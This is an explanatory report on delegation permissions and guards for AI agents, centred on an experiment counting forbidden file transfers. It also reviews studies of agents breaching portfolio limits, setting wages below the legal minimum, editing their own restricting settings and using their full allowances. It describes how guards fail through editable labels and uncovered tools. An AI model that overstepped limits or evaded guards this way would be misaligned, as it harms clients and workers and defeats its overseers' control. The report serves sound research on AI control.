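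Each agent has its own identity, separate from the employee's. According to Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, an agent that analyses accounting documents would start with no standing permissions and receive only the access it needs for that work. The company can later reduce or remove that access without affecting the employee's.

A system can also change an agent's permissions while the agent works, much as Khan and Syed propose. If an expense agent reads suspicious instructions and then attempts something unrelated to its task, the system could stop it from approving expenses but still let it review them.

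The rule that an agent can't have more authority than its user is attenuation at the first step of the chain, from person to agent. This rule doesn't have to prevent the kind of payment that Gallo describes. An employee who can't pay invoices could have an agent submit one to the finance department's payment service. If the employee is entitled to request the payment, the service would pay the invoice under its own authority.

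### When narrowing leaves no compliant path

Attenuation only removes permissions, so it can't supply one that a task turns out to need. When Tran-Truong and colleagues left the "transmit" operation out of the first grant, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Tripathi and colleagues' procedure checks for the necessary tool before it considers approval, so it denies the action if any agent in the chain lacks the tool, even if a manager has approved it.

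Suppose Alpha's agent may send the confidential file only to people at Alpha, and Alpha's specialist has left. The agent can't give a helper permission to send the file to Beta, because it has no such permission itself. This keeps the file from leaking, but it also means the agent can't finish the job within the rules, however it divides the work.

Since nobody in the chain can add Beta, one remedy is for an approver with more authority to issue a new grant that includes it. DelegateGuard's design allows this, but it requires the user's confirmation or a company rule before a new outside destination enters a grant. The agent also needs a permitted way to ask, and the answer has to arrive in time, which can be a serious obstacle when a group must approve. If each of three directors independently has an 80% chance of answering in time, a rule that requires two answers can be met in 90% of cases,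 but a rule that requires all three can be met in only 51%.

Alpha could also give the work to another specialist or create its own agent for it. The file would then stay inside the boundary, and nobody would have to approve a transfer. However, the result might be worse than Beta's, and the orchestrator has to know that the specialist exists. Under the intersection rule, the orchestrator must also have every tool the specialist needs.

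The remaining option is to change the data's label, which security engineers call declassification. Labels normally stay with data when an agent transforms it, so even a harmless one-line summary of a confidential contract remains confidential. An employee or a trusted program could remove the sensitive details and label the new copy as shareable. The agent must not be able to do this itself, because it could then escape any limit that depends on labels by relabelling the file.

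Even with the right labels, Alpha would need two grants, one for confidential files that stay inside the firm and another for shareable copies that may go to Beta. DelegateGuard checks the data label and the destination separately, so a single grant that covers both kinds of file and lists both Alpha and Beta as destinations would allow the agent to send the confidential file to Beta.

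## An experiment on allowed and forbidden delegation routes

The delegation experiment behind the Alpha story gave agents much the same choices as the story: keep the work inside the firm, get approval for a transfer, or send the file to Beta without permission. Abdullah X ran it as the main part of the first study from POLIS, his research programme on rules for multi-agent systems. The experiment compared written instructions with guards on the same tasks and counted both forbidden attempts and forbidden transfers.

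### The task and its payoffs

In each run, an agent at Alpha must get a piece of work done with a restricted file. The forbidden transfer to Beta's specialist is worth 10 points, and asking for approval is worth 9. Staying inside Alpha is worth between 2 and 10 points, depending on the run, and Abdullah X describes a lower value as more "pressure". When staying inside is worth 10 points, the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule. When it is worth 2, the forbidden transfer is worth five times as much, but still only one point more than asking for approval.

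The experiment used 96 scenarios, one for each combination of six subject areas, four scenario types and four levels of pressure. Four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Small 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini) each attempted every scenario under six sets of rules, for 384 runs per set and 2,304 in total. An agent could take at most six actions. Code decided whether a run broke the rule, so the results don't depend on a judging model.

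In one set of runs, the agent had no added rules and no guard. In three others, it had only written instructions: a short prompt, a prompt about where the file came from, or a detailed prompt. The detailed prompt said that a better specialist elsewhere was no reason to send a restricted file out, and that the restriction stayed with the file. It told the agent to use a permitted internal route if there was one, and otherwise to ask for approval or use an authorised way of removing the sensitive content.

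In the last two sets, a guard checked every action. In one set it checked the file's current status label, and in the other it checked the file's original restriction. In both sets, the agent was told about the guard and told that it could choose another action after a denial.

### Results under the six sets of rules

| Rules | Realized violations in 384 runs | Violation rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
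| None | 46 | 12.0% | 7.51 |
| Short prompt | 27 | 7.0% | 7.37 |
| Provenance prompt | 7 | 1.8% | 6.76 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 0% | 6.24 |
| Guard that reads the status label | 22 | 5.7% | 7.08 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction | 0 | 0% | 6.78 |

Agents with no rules earned the most, so a company that judged agents only by the value of their finished work would pick the least safe option.

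The detailed prompt and the guard that checks the original restriction both reached zero, and agents finished almost the same number of tasks within the rules under each:

| Runs out of 384 | No rules | Detailed prompt | Guard that checks the original restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a violation attempt | 46 | 0 | 51 |
| With a realized violation | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Finished within the rules | 332 (86.5%) | 365 (95.1%) | 367 (95.6%) |
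| Unfinished, with no violation | 6 | 19 | 17 |

Both therefore raised joint success by about nine percentage points. In this setting, preventing violations did not mean giving up on the work.

The average payoffs differ by about half a point, more than the completions do. Abdullah X deducts points for blocked actions and approvals, but too few to explain the gap. The gap probably arose because the detailed prompt told agents to take the inside route whenever there was one, even when it was worth only 2 points and approval was worth 9. A company that cares about the quality of the work might want to word that instruction differently.

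### Preventing attempts and containing them

No agent given the detailed prompt proposed a forbidden action. Agents running with the guard proposed forbidden actions in 51 runs, and the guard blocked every one.

The guard did not discourage the agents from attempting violations. They attempted them in 51 runs with the guard and 46 with no rules, a difference well within chance. Cartagena and Teixeira also found that enforcement didn't discourage attempts, but their agents learned of it only after it first blocked them. Abdullah X's agents knew about the guard from the start, so his experiment is a fairer test of deterrence. They also knew that they could try something else after a denial, so they risked little by attempting a violation.

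Of the 51 blocked runs, 44 (86%) later finished within the rules. The whole gain in joint success came from these recoveries. If the guard had ended each run at the first block, 323 runs would have finished within the rules, nine fewer than with no rules.

The recovery rate is high partly because the tasks made recovery easy. The agent had a short list of possible actions, and agents found a compliant path in 367 of the runs with this guard, so at least 95% of those runs had one. A customer-service agent whose only useful action is forbidden has no comparable alternative.

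### What happens when the prompt or the guard fails

If a prompt is the only safeguard and a new model ignores it in 5% of runs, 5% of runs end in a realized violation. A mild example occurred in the experiment when Abdullah X repeated some scenarios in three equivalent wordings. In those runs, agents with the detailed prompt broke the rule 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% with no rules and 0% with the guard that checks the original restriction. Rewording a task is a smaller change than switching models or losing part of the context.

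A guard used alone doesn't change what the agent tries to do. If an administrator switches the guard off, or the agent finds a tool that the guard doesn't cover, forbidden attempts become actual violations. At the rate Abdullah X measured, that would be about 133 violations per 1,000 runs, roughly the same as for agents given no rules.

A guard can also make wrong decisions while it is running. In 96 matched runs, a guard that relied on an editable status label allowed 22 violations, while one that checked the original restriction allowed none.

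None of the six sets of rules combined the detailed prompt with a guard, although a cautious company would probably use both. If agents attempt a violation in 5% of runs with the prompt, the guard misses 2% of attempts, and these failures are independent, a rough estimate is that violations would get through in 0.1% of runs.

| Protection | Realized violations per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 50 |
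| Guard alone | 2.7 |
| Both | 1 |

The 5% and 2% figures are invented, and real failures may not be independent. For example, a lying customer might both mislead the agent and supply the false fact the guard relies on. A prompt would also save the steps an agent loses when its actions are blocked.

The closest evidence on combining prompting with an external boundary comes from Millstone and colleagues, who compared prompted agents with and without their boundary. Adding the boundary raised the share of trials with useful work and no leak for all four models. The average gain was 21.8 percentage points when scored by the first judging model and 19.1 when scored by a second.

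### Pressure on the compliant route

With no rules, violations became more common as the inside route lost value. Each step up in pressure added about 6.5 percentage points to the violation rate. The fitted rate rose from about 2% when the inside route was worth as much as Beta's specialist to about 22% when it was worth least. The share of runs that finished within the rules fell by 4.8 points per step.

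The short prompt may have weakened this effect, but the change could be due to chance (p = 0.12). There were no violations at any level of pressure with the detailed prompt or with the guard that checks the original restriction.

This suggests that a company could discourage forbidden delegation without a prompt or a guard, by improving the permitted route. If Alpha's own specialist does good work, an agent has little reason to send the file elsewhere. A company that sees many blocked attempts could check whether the permitted route is too slow or produces poor work, as well as whether the agent is at fault.

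Abdullah X's agents could always accept fewer points. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested what happens when no permitted action can meet the target. In one of their simulations, an agent manages a portfolio for 30 periods under a limit on how much it may put into a risky asset. Its target return rises every ten periods, while a matched control run keeps the first target throughout.

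All eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten periods. Once the target exceeded what a permitted trade could deliver, an average of 87.5% of their actions broke the limit. The models in the control runs never broke it. GPT-5.4 went from no violations to 100% in one step, so a company watching for a gradual rise would have had no warning. These rates leave out periods in which the agent took no action.

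The models differed more in a second simulation, where the agent sets wages. By the last ten periods, the cost target implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never set a wage below the minimum, but the other five models did in 47% to 100% of their decisions.

A return target can be more dangerous than an explicit request to break the rule. In single decisions about the portfolio limit, all eight models complied with the limit when a user asked them to exceed it. When they had only a return target, two of the models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions. A safety test that consists only of forbidden requests would miss these violations.

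A guard could block these trades, but it couldn't make the target reachable. The agent should stay within the limit and report that it missed the target, so the company has to accept such a report as a proper outcome.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines pressure from people and institutions. Agents that had been complying stopped when a manager authorised an exception, or when a user cited a deadline or a budget. Stating a fine also led agents to justify violations by weighing costs against benefits. Besanson derived this weakness of penalties theoretically, and it suggests that prompts should state prohibitions outright and leave out the penalties for breaking them.

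### Telling agents the size of a limit

POLIS also includes a smaller experiment on a limit that code enforces perfectly. Four agents share 100 units of computing capacity, and each makes one request. Code cuts any request above 30 down to 30. The agents know this limit in only some of the runs.

Abdullah X looked at agents that needed fewer than 30 units. When each agent worked only for its own benefit, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 of 256 when the number was hidden to 7 of 256 when it was visible. When the agents worked for the group's benefit, these requests rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to treat 30 as a ceiling and ask only for what the task required reduced both the 7 and the 16 to zero.

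The effect is small, and no agent exceeded its allowance. But it shows a drawback of telling agents their limits, since some will use their full allowance. An expense agent told it may spend up to $200 without approval might gradually spend closer to $200.

### Limits of the experiment

The study is a preprint by one author, and its tasks are short and artificial. All 5,280 runs, including the side experiments, cost about three dollars in model fees. Abdullah X says that his results compare sets of rules under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. By the Wilson calculation described earlier, the two zero results are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

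The four main models are small or no longer current, and they behaved differently from one another. DeepSeek V3.2 produced 18 of the 22 violations that the status-label guard admitted, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini produced none. Each model attempted each scenario only once under each set of rules.

Abdullah X ran three further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B, on a selection of scenarios with strong conflict. When given no rules, the models broke the rule in 40.3% of runs. With either the detailed prompt or the guard that checks the original restriction, they never broke it and finished every task. The pattern therefore isn't limited to the four main models, but the newest systems haven't been tested.

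A successful handover ends the run, so the specialist that receives the file never acts. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent chooses a permitted route, but it doesn't test attenuation and can't show whether a helper would respect the limits it inherits. In a further 576 runs, Abdullah X assigned different models to the roles in the workflow, but again only the first agent acted.

The most serious problem for comparing prompts with guards is that the agents received different information. The detailed prompt explained the rule, recommended the inside route and mentioned approval. The agents with a guard learned what the guard checked and that they could continue after a denial. Differences between the two groups may therefore come from the advice, so the experiment can't show whether rules work better when stated in a prompt or enforced in code. Abdullah X plans a follow-up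 that varies the information, the enforcement and the description of the guard separately.

The distinction between preventing attempts and containing them holds despite these objections, because it depends on two counts from the same runs and not on how realistic the tasks are. The finding that a blocked agent can return to a permitted route also holds, although the 86% recovery rate may not apply elsewhere. The detailed prompt's perfect score is the least safe result to generalise, because agents in *ScopeBench* often crossed clearly stated boundaries.

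### Related tests on newer models

No one appears to have independently replicated the delegation experiment yet. The closest parallel is *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026), a study of an agent that can change its own settings, some of which limit what it may do. Users made ordinary requests and gave the agent permission to change settings. Like Abdullah X, Hossain and Mahmud counted attempts separately from changes that took effect.

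With no protection, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 runs. With a check outside the model, it attempted a forbidden change in 26 of 72 runs and saved none. When the tool's description also named the protected settings, the model attempted a forbidden change in 25 of 71 runs and again saved none. The check evidently didn't discourage attempts here either, even when the agent was told what it covered. Across this model and a much smaller one, agents attempted 65 forbidden changes in 167 guarded runs, and none took effect. GPT-5.6 Luna made permitted changes about as often with the check as without it.

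Written prohibitions were less effective here than in Abdullah X's experiment. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which GPT-5.6 Luna saved a forbidden change.

| Prohibition in the prompt | User named the setting | User described only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8 |
| Names the protected settings | 0 | 10 |
| Describes the forbidden effects | 19 | 0 |

Each prohibition worked only on requests phrased in its own terms. A prompt with both texts reduced saved changes from 12 to 4 in 36 runs. Abdullah X's detailed prompt may have done so well partly because his tasks and his rule used the same vocabulary.

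Hossain and Mahmud built the software they tested, and they used only six requests of each kind, which they repeated. A single pass with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a similar result. Without protection, the two models saved forbidden changes in 13 of 22 runs. With the check, they attempted forbidden changes in 15 of 24 runs and saved none.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran financial tasks with blocking switched on and off to separate attempted violations from outcomes. Two models followed the rules perfectly when they could only write text, but violation rates reached 85% once they had tools. Yu and colleagues warn that when a guard blocks violations, a clean record can hide a model's persistent attempts.

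*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also tested prompts against requests designed to make an agent break policy rules, such as a limit on transfers. Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in more than 98% of these cases without the policy and in 13% to 15% with it. With the policy, it also rejected about 9% of harmless requests.

The external guards in that study were also language models, and they let between 8% and 33% of the attacks through on the main test set. The best result came from a guard that Shang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services had trained for the purpose, but it also wrongly blocked a call in 7.5% of harmless cases. The zero in Abdullah X's experiment came from a guard that applied a single exact rule and had a reliable record to check.

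A count of zero forbidden actions can also mean that the guard had nothing to block. Hossain and Mahmud ran a separate evaluation with six hostile web pages, and no forbidden action took effect in any of three runs. According to their log of attempts, the models never proposed one.
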